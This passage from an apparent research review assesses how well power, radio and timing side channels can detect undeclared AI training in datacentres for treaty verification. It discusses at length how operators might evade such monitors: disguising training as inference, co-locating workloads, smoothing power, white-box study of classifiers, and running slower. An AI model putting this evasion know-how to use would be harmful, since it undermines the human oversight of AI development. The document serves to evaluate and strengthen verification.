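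Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to an investigation rather than a finding of guilt. The operator may have made a mistake or had a good reason to depart from the declaration. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors review the code, but they leave open how often inspectors could do so and how much they could see. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* also takes its threshold from declared inference, but it responds only to a regular rhythm, so it would miss many other kinds of undeclared work.

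A commercial operator would have far more to declare than one small model. Every model and serving arrangement might need its own recordings, and Kimpson didn't test how well the method works as the number of declared workloads grows. A wider range of declared work would probably also make hidden training harder to detect. The experiment used one GPU, whereas Scher and Thiergart were considering clusters of many chips.

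The high detection rates also apply only to fixed disguises. Kimpson didn't test an operator who adjusts a disguise to lower its score, and with margins this thin, a small adjustment might evade detection. The recordings include ordinary LoRA but not LoRA diluted with inference, which was the hardest disguise for earlier classifiers to detect.

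## Closed candidate sets, rare events and unfamiliar workloads

Kimpson's monitor can flag an unfamiliar workload because it looks for any departure from the declared work. Most of the other classifiers can only choose from a fixed list of answers. In *PAGE404* (2026), for example, a spy program shares a computer with its victim, and the researchers trained classifiers on recordings of a set of applications to identify which one the victim is running. If the victim ran anything else, the classifiers would still output an application from that set.

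The closed-world assumption is that every workload a classifier is given belongs to a class in its training data. This raises reported accuracy because the right answer is always among the classifier's options. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on listed workloads, but 20% of the workloads at a real site aren't on the list, it gets all of those wrong and its overall accuracy falls to 0.95 × 0.8, or 76%.

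Adding a class for other work only partly solves the problem. An unfamiliar application might resemble none of the 25 programs in Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI class. If their classifier labelled it as training, an honest operator would face a false accusation. An unfamiliar kind of training could also pass as permitted work.

### What happened in website fingerprinting

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) discusses this problem in the use of machine learning to detect network intrusions. Kimpson cites it for the point that unusual behaviour is hard to detect when permitted behaviour is open-ended. A rule requiring operators to declare every workload avoids part of this difficulty, because any undeclared workload then breaks the rule, whether or not it is harmful.

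Researchers have measured the effect of the closed-world assumption in website fingerprinting, where an observer tries to identify the web page someone is visiting from the timing, size and direction of encrypted messages. The usual target is Tor, a network that hides its users' destinations by passing their traffic through three relays. The first such attack on Tor identified the right page 3% of the time among 775 pages, and later attacks exceeded 90% among 100 pages. In 2013, the Tor Project's *A Critique of Website Traffic Fingerprinting Attacks* pointed out that a closed-world test simulates people who use Tor only to view a small set of censored pages.

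Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, then changed the test conditions one at a time. These results are for one classifier choosing among 100 pages:

| Difference between fitting and test data | Accuracy without the difference | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| A second page starts loading half a second after the first | 77% | 10% |
| Tor Browser 3.5, then the older 2.4.7 | 76% | 16% |
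| Tor Browser 3.5, then 3.5.2.1 | 76% | 72% |
| Network in Leuven, then New York | 67% | 9% |
| Network in Singapore, then New York | 76% | 69% |

Accuracy also fell over time, dropping below 50% in less than ten days as the pages changed. The two network tests had very different results, probably because the Singapore and New York machines were both in data centres owned by the same company, while the Leuven machine was at a university. A test at a new location may therefore be easy or hard, depending on how much the conditions differ.

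Juarez and colleagues also ran an open-world test, in which the classifier had to detect visits to four monitored pages among visits to about 35,000 pages. It was more than 90% accurate, detecting 80% of visits to monitored pages and wrongly flagging 2.6% of the others. But if people were equally likely to visit any of 30,000 pages, only 0.4% of the visits it flagged would be to monitored pages.

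People don't visit pages equally often, and the four monitored pages included the home pages of Google and Facebook. In browsing logs from 80 paid participants, the four home pages accounted for 3.5% of visits, which would make 53% of flags right. For four less popular pages, with 0.5% of visits, the same calculation gives about 13%. (The paper prints 0.13%, apparently by writing the fraction 0.13 as a percentage.)

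Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, attributed such failures to attacks that sacrifice precision to maximize recall. Cherubin and colleagues later tested an attack on traffic from real Tor users and found it effective only for small sets of monitored pages.

More recent results are much better. For *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026) ran a guard relay, the first relay in a Tor connection. They combined real users' traffic, recorded without addresses or destinations, with their own automated browsers' visits to monitored pages. Even when the monitored visits in the training and test data came from different networks, the best attack had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 92.2%. A guard relay can also separate pages that load at the same time, which avoids one of the problems that Juarez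 and colleagues found.

In that test, about one visit in 11 was to a monitored page. The two figures imply a false-positive rate of at most about 0.42%. At that rate, if only one visit in 1,000 were to a monitored page, about 18% of flags would be correct.

The size of these drops doesn't carry over to GPUs, because web pages change from day to day while a neural network runs much the same operations each time. But the need for open-world tests does carry over, since closed-world scores were a poor guide to how well each attack worked on real traffic.

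### Letting a classifier answer "unknown"

The simplest way to add an "unknown" answer is to reject any label whose estimated probability is below a threshold. When Juarez and colleagues did this, false positives in their largest open-world test fell from 647 to 235, and the classifier still detected as many monitored visits. The results were less favourable on pages from real users' browsing logs. For one user, wrong labels fell from 344 to 32, but correct labels also fell from 56 to about 27.

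Few side-channel studies of neural networks include an unknown class. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) does, using radio signals instead of power. Three devices trained a shared model by federated learning over a 5G mobile network, where the base station broadcasts unencrypted messages that specify when each device can send or receive data, and how much. A classifier used five minutes of these messages to determine whether a device was training a convolutional network, a recurrent network or a transformer, with a macro-F1 of 0.930.

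The researchers then tested the classifier on unfamiliar model variants and on traffic unrelated to federated learning. They set the threshold so that it would accept about 90% of recordings from the three known families. It rejected only 11.1% of the unfamiliar recordings and assigned the rest to a known family. Macro-F1 for the known recordings it accepted was still 0.909.

The threshold rejected about 10% of familiar recordings and 11.1% of unfamiliar ones, so the classifier's confidence gave almost no indication of whether a recording was familiar. However, the unfamiliar recordings included new model variants, which Shuvo and colleagues don't report separately. If some were variants of a known family, assigning them to that family could be correct, so the 88.9% acceptance rate for unfamiliar recordings may overstate the problem.

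Confidence is a poor test of familiarity because of how classifiers usually calculate it. Many give each class a score z and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(zⱼ)

The sum covers only the known classes, and only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 8, 4 and 3 give the first class a probability of 97.6%. Scores of −8, −12 and −13 give the same result, even though all three are low. A classifier can be highly confident about a workload that fits none of its classes if one class scores well above the others.

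The other results with an unknown class are hard to compare with this one. Arefin and Serwadda's accuracy at a USB port rose when they added an unknown class, but they don't explain why. Karimi and colleagues identified more than 85% of unfamiliar supercomputer jobs, but their known classes were groups of similar power traces, not types of program.

### When training is rare

Even when every workload is familiar, most of a classifier's alarms can be false if training is rare. Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. If a verifier checked 10,000 windows and 10 of them were training, a classifier with those rates would correctly flag about 10 × 0.989, or 9.9 windows. It would wrongly flag about 9,990 × 0.0306, or 306, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

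In general, the share of flags that are right is

p × R ÷ [p × R + (1 − p) × F]

where p is the share of windows that are training, R is the recall and F is the false-positive rate. If R and F stay the same, the results for 10,000 windows are:

| Training windows | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
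| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 306 | 0.3% |

Rahman and Tajdari's precision of 97.4% is consistent with this. Together with their other figures, it implies that about 54% of the windows in their test covered training workloads.

The study's main test used 30-second windows that started every 15 seconds, so one GPU produces 5,760 windows a day. At a false-positive rate of 3.06%, a GPU that never runs training would cause about 176 false flags a day. A site with 10,000 such GPUs would cause about 1.8 million a day.

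Training isn't always rare. During a month-long training run, nearly every window from a GPU in use is training. The 10-in-10,000 example is closer to a short run on one GPU, or to a site where 10 of 10,000 GPUs are training. At a site that only serves users, every training flag is a false positive, however accurate the classifier is.

### Raising the threshold

A verifier can reduce false flags by raising the probability required for the classifier to flag a window. If this lowered recall to 90% in the example with 10 training windows, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3.06% to about 0.09% for half of the flags to be right. Whether that is possible depends on how much the classifier's scores for training and permitted work overlap.

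Confirming such a low rate also takes a lot of data. If a test finds no false alarms in n independent recordings, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n (the 95% upper limit). Confirming a rate below 0.09% would take more than 3,300 independent recordings of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp have 420, so even a perfect score would only show that the rate is below about 0.7%.

A threshold can also be sensitive to small changes in the permitted work. Kimpson set the threshold for a conventional classifier at the 95th percentile of its scores on declared work, the same rule used for the monitor. Because 98.8% of those scores were exactly zero, the threshold was zero. Once the classifier's first stage had labelled a window as AI, a vote for training from one of the second stage's 500 decision trees was enough to flag it.

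### Requiring several flags

A verifier can also wait for several flags before raising an alarm. Kimpson's monitor requires flags on three of five consecutive windows. If each false flag were independent, with a probability f of 3.06%, the chance of at least three in five windows would be

10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵

or about 0.027%. This is less than a hundredth of the rate for a single window, and the classifier would still detect nearly all training that lasted for all five.

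But false flags often have a shared cause. A classifier that mistakes one program for training may flag every window in which that program runs, and requiring more flags won't help. The table applies the three-of-five rule to 10,000 groups of five windows, where 10 groups are training throughout:

| Assumption about false flags | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
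| All are independent | 10 | 3 | 79% |
| A tenth come from programs that the classifier always flags | 10 | 33 | 23% |
| All come from programs that the classifier always flags | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Even a small share of persistent errors therefore removes most of the benefit.

Kimpson's results show how strongly flags can cluster. A conventional classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of decode windows and raised three false alarms in 28.5 minutes of decode, about 50 times as many as the three-of-five rule would have produced if the flags had been independent. The flags clustered partly because neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds of data, so one brief disturbance can affect several windows. Rahman and Tajdari's windows overlap by half, so their errors are probably correlated as well.

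Spacing the windows farther apart would reduce errors caused by brief disturbances, but not those caused by a program the classifier always misclassifies. A second sensor would help more if it tended to misclassify different programs. Inspectors might need to investigate a consistently misclassified program only once, but if they then set the monitor to ignore its signal, they would have to make sure the operator couldn't disguise training by producing the same signal.

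### Moving a classifier from one study to another

Kimpson tested whether classifiers built on Gargiulo and Kulp's design would work on separate recordings, including the co-located run that the declared-work monitor had only narrowly detected. Kimpson fitted one classifier to the 300 new traces that followed the earlier design and two to Gargiulo and Kulp's published traces. One of those two used only ordinary workloads, and the other also used disguised training.

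| Kimpson's recordings | New traces, same design | Published ordinary traces | Published ordinary and disguised traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly run training | Not reported | 100% flagged | 100% flagged |
| Hidden training, half of GPU time | 0.6% flagged | 0% flagged | 100% flagged |
| Declared decode | 0% flagged | 0% flagged | 0% flagged |
| Declared prefill | 100% flagged | 2.4% flagged | 100% flagged |

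The classifier fitted to the new traces had done well on held-out workloads from its own collection, but here it missed nearly all the hidden training and flagged all the honest prefill. A different threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the classifier flags high scores and almost every hidden training window scored lower than every prefill window.

The two classifiers fitted to published traces made opposite errors. One missed the hidden run completely, although it caught two other runs in which training took about 25% and 75% of the GPU's time. The other caught all three runs but mislabelled every prefill window as training, probably because the disguised traces in its fitting data contain a lot of inference, so it learned to treat some inference-like signals as training. Kimpson points out that a verifier couldn't have predicted either outcome from the fitting data.

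The second classifier's problem would not have shown up in an average. It flagged 16.7% of declared inference overall, which is within the 20% limit of Kimpson's basic check, but only because the recordings contained five times as much decode as prefill. With equal amounts of each, it would have flagged 50%.

All three classifiers classified decode correctly, even though Gargiulo and Kulp's inference traces contain no decoding. Two of the three failed on prefill, which those traces do resemble. So a workload's general description poorly predicted whether a classifier would recognize it.

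Kimpson cautions against drawing strong conclusions from these results. The AI workloads in the continuous recordings all used one small transformer, while Gargiulo and Kulp used much larger models. The studies also differed in sampling rate, features and filtering, which changes the signal above about 10 kHz. Kimpson's version of the method was less accurate than the original on the published traces, so the two refitted classifiers may be weaker than Gargiulo and Kulp's.

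But the differences in equipment can't explain why the classifier fitted to new traces failed, because Kimpson recorded those traces on the same GPU and with the same probe as the test recordings. The failure must come mainly from the workloads or from changes between recording sessions. Both studies also used the same GPU model, hosted by the same company. A real inspection could involve much larger differences.

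Another classifier did much better because Kimpson fitted it to the declared work, open training and non-AI programs from the continuous recordings. Kimpson gave it no examples of disguised training, but it detected the whole hidden run, though it also wrongly flagged 5.3% of decode windows. In this experiment, recordings of the site's own ordinary workloads were more useful than a large collection from another study.

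### What each kind of held-out test supports

A held-out score applies only to the kind of change the researchers tested. *NVBleed* (2025), a study of signals from the connections between GPUs, used one of the weakest kinds of test. The researchers recorded each application 50 times, then used 80% of all the recordings to fit the classifier and 20% to test it. The classifier had therefore been fitted to recordings of every application in the test, so its score mainly shows that the recordings were repeatable.

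| What the researchers held out | Example | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Individual recordings | *NVBleed*, with an 80–20 split | Recognizing the same programs under the same conditions |
| Runs | Rahman and Tajdari, 98.2% accuracy | Recognizing new runs of familiar workloads |
| Models | Gargiulo and Kulp, 97% accuracy | Classifying unfamiliar language models on the same GPU |
| GPU models | Rahman and Tajdari, 99.8–100% accuracy | Classifying mostly familiar workloads on a new GPU model |
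| Days | Kimpson, 0.6% of decode windows wrongly flagged | Accepting the same declared work on the same machine at another time |
| Disguises | Rahman and Tajdari, 92.2% average detection | Detecting a new disguise when the fitting data includes related ones |
| Studies | Kimpson, 0–100% detection of one hidden run | Using a classifier on recordings from a separate project |
| Kinds of workload | Shuvo and colleagues, 11.1% of unfamiliar recordings rejected | Recognizing that a workload is outside every known class |

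What the fitting data leaves out can change the result a lot, even with the same recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier had much more trouble with an unfamiliar disguise than with an unfamiliar language model. For LoRA diluted with inference, their hardest disguise, detection was 30–74% when the fitting data included no disguises, 48–88% when it included the other three, and 86–100% when it included diluted LoRA but not the language model in the test. These figures exclude the extra rule for detecting weight updates.

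Most of these tests change one thing at a time, but a verifier might face a new model, a software update and a new disguise at once. Separate scores for each don't show how the classifier would perform on the combination. In their work on Tor, Juarez and colleagues likewise measured the effect of each changed condition but didn't examine in depth what happened when several changed together.

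## How strong the adversaries in these studies were

A software update can accidentally make a classifier misidentify workloads, but an operator who is hiding training will look for the changes that cause the most errors. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on how hard the operator in the test tried to evade detection.

### Five levels of resistance

The table sorts 23 of the experiments on identifying neural networks, AI training or supercomputer jobs by the highest level of resistance in their main tests. Each appears once.

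| What the observed party did | Number | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Ran its work normally | 19 | Batina; Horváth; Gupta; Maia; Xiao; Horvath; Arefin and Serwadda (two); O'Brien Weiss; Gao; Patwari; Malan; Chaudhuri; Motta; Oyaniyi; Copos and Peisert; Köhler; Karimi; Tang |
| Used only disguises that were in the classifier's fitting data | 0 | None |
| Used disguises that were not in the fitting data | 2 | Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson |
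| Knew how the classifier worked, for one round | 2 | Rahman and Tajdari; *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* |
| Kept adapting to the classifier in use | 0 | None |

Every study that tested familiar disguises also tested unfamiliar ones. The empty bottom row is a more serious gap because no study tested an adversary who keeps studying the classifier and changing the disguise, which a real operator could do for as long as an agreement lasted.

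Rahman and Tajdari came closest to testing a classifier against an operator who had studied it. One of their white-box disguises queried a live copy of the classifier while training ran. But the verifier moved last in every round, so the final classifier was never tested against such an operator.

In the simulated datacentre, the operator knew the detector from the start. However, the researchers tested the eight strategies one at a time, and an operator could combine them. A later variant of one strategy hid more recordings than any of the original eight, so a longer search might find even better disguises.

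No operator in these experiments had white-box access to a classifier that reads a real external sensor. Kimpson tested an operator who trains while inspectors record the reference, but used ordinary training runs instead of searching for the most damaging ones.

Besides testing more disguises, a verifier can deal with an adaptive operator by using the energy limit that Kimpson, Baker and Graham calculated. It covers every strategy that fits the meter's readings, including ones nobody has thought of, but it is very loose unless the verifier knows the declared work in detail.

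### Why experiments on model theft had no opponent

A company whose network is being copied normally doesn't know that anyone is watching, so it doesn't change how it runs the network. Recordings of ordinary behaviour are therefore a realistic way to test whether a network can be stolen. Kimpson points out that the supercomputer studies also rely on jobs not being disguised, because the operators had no reason to hide their own jobs.

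If the victim starts running extra work to obscure the signal, the thief can also adapt by buying the same GPU, running the same extra work and training a new classifier.

Under an agreement, the operator knows about the sensor and can change the workload after the verifier has chosen a classifier. The operator also has a stronger motive to accept a slowdown. A company that masks its traces slows down every request it serves to guard against a theft that may never happen, whereas an operator planning a forbidden training run knows that someone is looking for it.

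### Masking a trace

Several researchers tested whether running other workloads on the same chip can mask a network's trace. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers let the observer retrain the classifier on masked traces.

| Study | What changed the trace | Did the researchers refit the classifier? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia and colleagues | Unrelated work on the same GPU | No | Accuracy fell below 50% |
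| Patwari and colleagues | A background encryption program | No | Accuracy fell from 99% to as low as 16.9% |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | A background matrix multiplication program | Not stated | Accuracy stayed at about 89% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | A disguise that varied how heavily training used the GPU | Yes, with other disguises | Detection rose from 6% to 94% |

The largest drops in accuracy come from classifiers fitted only to clean recordings. Rahman and Tajdari's result suggests that refitting can reverse much of the loss, even without examples of the particular disguise. However, their classifiers only had to recognize training, while Maia and Patwari's had to identify a design.

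*DeepCloak* (2018) proposes a more targeted kind of masking, though for ordinary programs rather than neural networks. It uses adversarial examples, inputs altered to mislead a particular classifier, to hide a program from an observer who reads a processor's performance counters. The disguise provides lasting protection only if it still works after the observer retrains the classifier.

Refitting the detectors can help only if the sensor still picks up some difference between training and permitted work. In the simulated datacentre, smoothing the jumps between high and low power did not make training harder to detect, because the rhythm of the training steps remained. Energy storage could remove that rhythm too, and refitting could not then recover it from the same meter.

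### Covert cryptocurrency mining

Covert cryptocurrency mining is the closest earlier case of someone trying to hide what a computer is running. Miners earn coins by repeating a fixed calculation as fast as they can. In cryptojacking, criminals mine on other people's computers, and the owners pay for the electricity.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, tried to detect cryptocurrency mining by counting 28 kinds of processor event, such as cache misses and mispredicted branches, on two laptops. They recorded each program 50 times, taking ten readings a second for 30 seconds. Half the recordings came from mining 11 currencies and half from 11 other demanding tasks, including video calls, a game and scientific simulations.

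A random forest separated mining from the other tasks with 100% accuracy on one laptop and 99.9% on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Five seconds of data was enough for nearly the same result. The main test used a random split, so the same programs appeared in both the training and test data. But accuracy stayed above 99% when the researchers trained the classifier on one Bitcoin mining program and tested it on another. A classifier trained on one processor model didn't work on another.

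Real cryptojackers already take precautions, such as pausing while the owner is using the computer. Gangwal and colleagues discuss evading their classifier by mining more slowly or by running extra calculations that change the event counts. They tested neither method, because both would reduce the miner's income and they assumed a miner wants to maximize profit.

This assumption is questionable for someone using stolen machines, who doesn't pay for the hardware or electricity. Mining at a fifth of full speed for 30 days earns as much as mining at full speed for six days, so it is much more profitable if full-speed mining would be discovered after one day.

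*SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptojacking malware, lists several more detectors based on performance counters. *MagTracer* (2023), which Gargiulo and Kulp cite as an example of defensive monitoring, detects mining on GPUs from their magnetic leakage. That leakage is closer than performance counters to the signal Gargiulo and Kulp measure with their current probe.

Cryptomining detection is a better model for a cloud company watching its customers than for an inspector watching a datacentre's owner. A laptop's owner can run monitoring software with administrator rights, while the miner is an intruder. A cloud company likewise controls the machines its customers rent. Rahman and Tajdari consider such a customer, who might also split a training run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting threshold. Detecting that would require each company to recognize training on its own GPUs.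 An inspector enforcing an international agreement would face a suspected party that owns the machines and controls all their software.

### Whether the operator should see the classifier

Rahman and Tajdari treat an adversary's white-box access to the detector as a disaster. This is reasonable for a cloud company or a national regulator, because neither has to show the people it monitors exactly how it detects forbidden work, and secrecy makes that work harder to disguise.

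States that distrust each other would probably insist on inspecting the classifier before signing an agreement. Each would want to examine any software that could be used to accuse it, and to check that the software didn't collect more than the agreement allowed. Operators would then normally have white-box access to the classifier, and results from studies in which they lacked it would overstate the classifier's accuracy.

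A secret classifier might not stay secret. Scher and Thiergart assume that well-resourced states will try to defeat verification, and such a state could steal the classifier or learn its weaknesses by observing which workloads led to an inspection. Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier and invited others to attack it, so anyone who used that version unchanged would face white-box adversaries from the start.

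Revealing how a detector works does less harm when the detector relies on something hard to change. The detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* still caught most simulated runs when the operator knew everything about it, because GPUs that train together have to keep stopping to exchange data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on many features, including patterns of memory use that one of their disguises imitated.

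The two sides could also agree on a public classifier but keep the times and places of measurement secret. This would stop an operator from behaving well only during checks, but it wouldn't help against a disguise that runs all the time.

For agreements between states, it is therefore safer to assume that the operator has white-box access to the classifier. A fair test would let the operator study each refitted classifier before the researchers reported its detection rate.

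### An operator who is willing to wait

A classifier that an operator can fool may still be useful if fooling it is too burdensome. Rahman and Tajdari expect this to be true for frontier models, and slowdowns like those Gargiulo and Kulp measured could deter a company that is racing its competitors.

But an agreement that stops competitors from training also removes much of the pressure to hurry. If nobody else is training, a hidden run that takes three times as long can still put its operator ahead.

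Waiting is also risky, because a longer run gives the verifier more chances to detect it. Suppose a disguise reduces the chance of detection to 1% a day. A 100-day run would have a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of escaping detection. If the disguise stretches the run to 300 days, that chance falls to 5% (0.99³⁰⁰).

That calculation assumes that the chance of detection each day is independent, but a disguise that works today may work tomorrow for the same reason. In the simulation, most of the runs that escaped detection for a day would have escaped it indefinitely. A patient operator could therefore benefit a lot from finding one reliable disguise, and could find it more easily by rehearsing on similar equipment beforehand.

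How much computing an operator loses by hiding a workload also depends on what the GPUs would otherwise be doing. In Kimpson's co-location runs, training used capacity that the declared inference left spare. Kimpson doesn't report the resulting loss, and the monitor detected the training, but an operator with many underused servers could lose much less than the published slowdowns suggest.

A verifier could make evasion harder by restricting the hardware. Scher and Thiergart consider limits on the connections between chips especially promising. In their example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside. The outside connection would carry enough data for text inference but too little to share training gradients efficiently. This would slow large training runs whether or not the operator disguised them, although training within one group of chips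 would still be possible. Better methods for training across slow connections would also weaken the limit.

### When the readings themselves are false

All four studies with disguised workloads assume that the operator can change what the GPU does but can't forge the readings the verifier receives.

Telemetry may be hard to protect in hardware when the operator physically possesses the chips. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to protect work from the machine's owner, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* points out that its guarantees don't cover advanced physical attacks. Other researchers have already broken the mode at low cost.

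The paper's alternative, timing calculations that the verifier sends to the GPU, doesn't require trusting either the GPU or its host computer. The inputs are unpredictable, and the verifier checks the answer as well as the time. The researchers tested four kinds of challenge on NVIDIA T4 and H100 GPUs:

| Challenge | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Search for an input that gives a sufficiently small hash | Competition for computing units and memory | Times vary randomly, so the verifier needs many samples |
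| A chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous answer | Competition for general-purpose computing units | Uses the GPU continuously |
| Multiply large matrices | Competition for tensor cores | High power use |
| Hash data stored in GPU memory | Whether the data is still there | Takes up a large part of the memory |

In the first three, running a language model alongside the challenge slowed the answers, and larger models generally slowed them more. The chain of calculations had much more predictable timing than the hash search, so a delay in it is easier to notice.

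In the memory test, the verifier places a block of random data in the GPU's memory, 60 GB in the H100 experiment, and later asks for a hash that requires reading the data in an unpredictable order. Moving the data to the host computer's memory added more than 350 milliseconds to the response time. When the researchers also ran Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large to fit beside the data, some of the data moved to the host and the answers slowed visibly.

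The verifier can issue this test at random times, so it uses almost no extra power and barely slows permitted work that fits in the remaining memory. But the test takes up 60 GB, three quarters of the memory on an 80 GB H100. It therefore works partly by leaving too little room for a large model, so it would also hinder an honest operator serving one.

None of the four challenges is yet a training detector. The experiments measured competition from language model inference but didn't compare it with training. Inference and training both use tensor cores and GPU memory, so a slow answer can show that the GPU is busy but not which of the two it is running. The researchers set no alarm thresholds and reported no false-positive or false-negative rates.

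They also do not claim full resistance to an adversary. Their design accepts answers from another GPU of the same model, which is a problem if the verifier needs to know what one particular GPU is doing. At present, the challenges could help a verifier check whether an operator has given a plausible account of how busy its GPUs are, but the verifier would need another signal to identify the workload.
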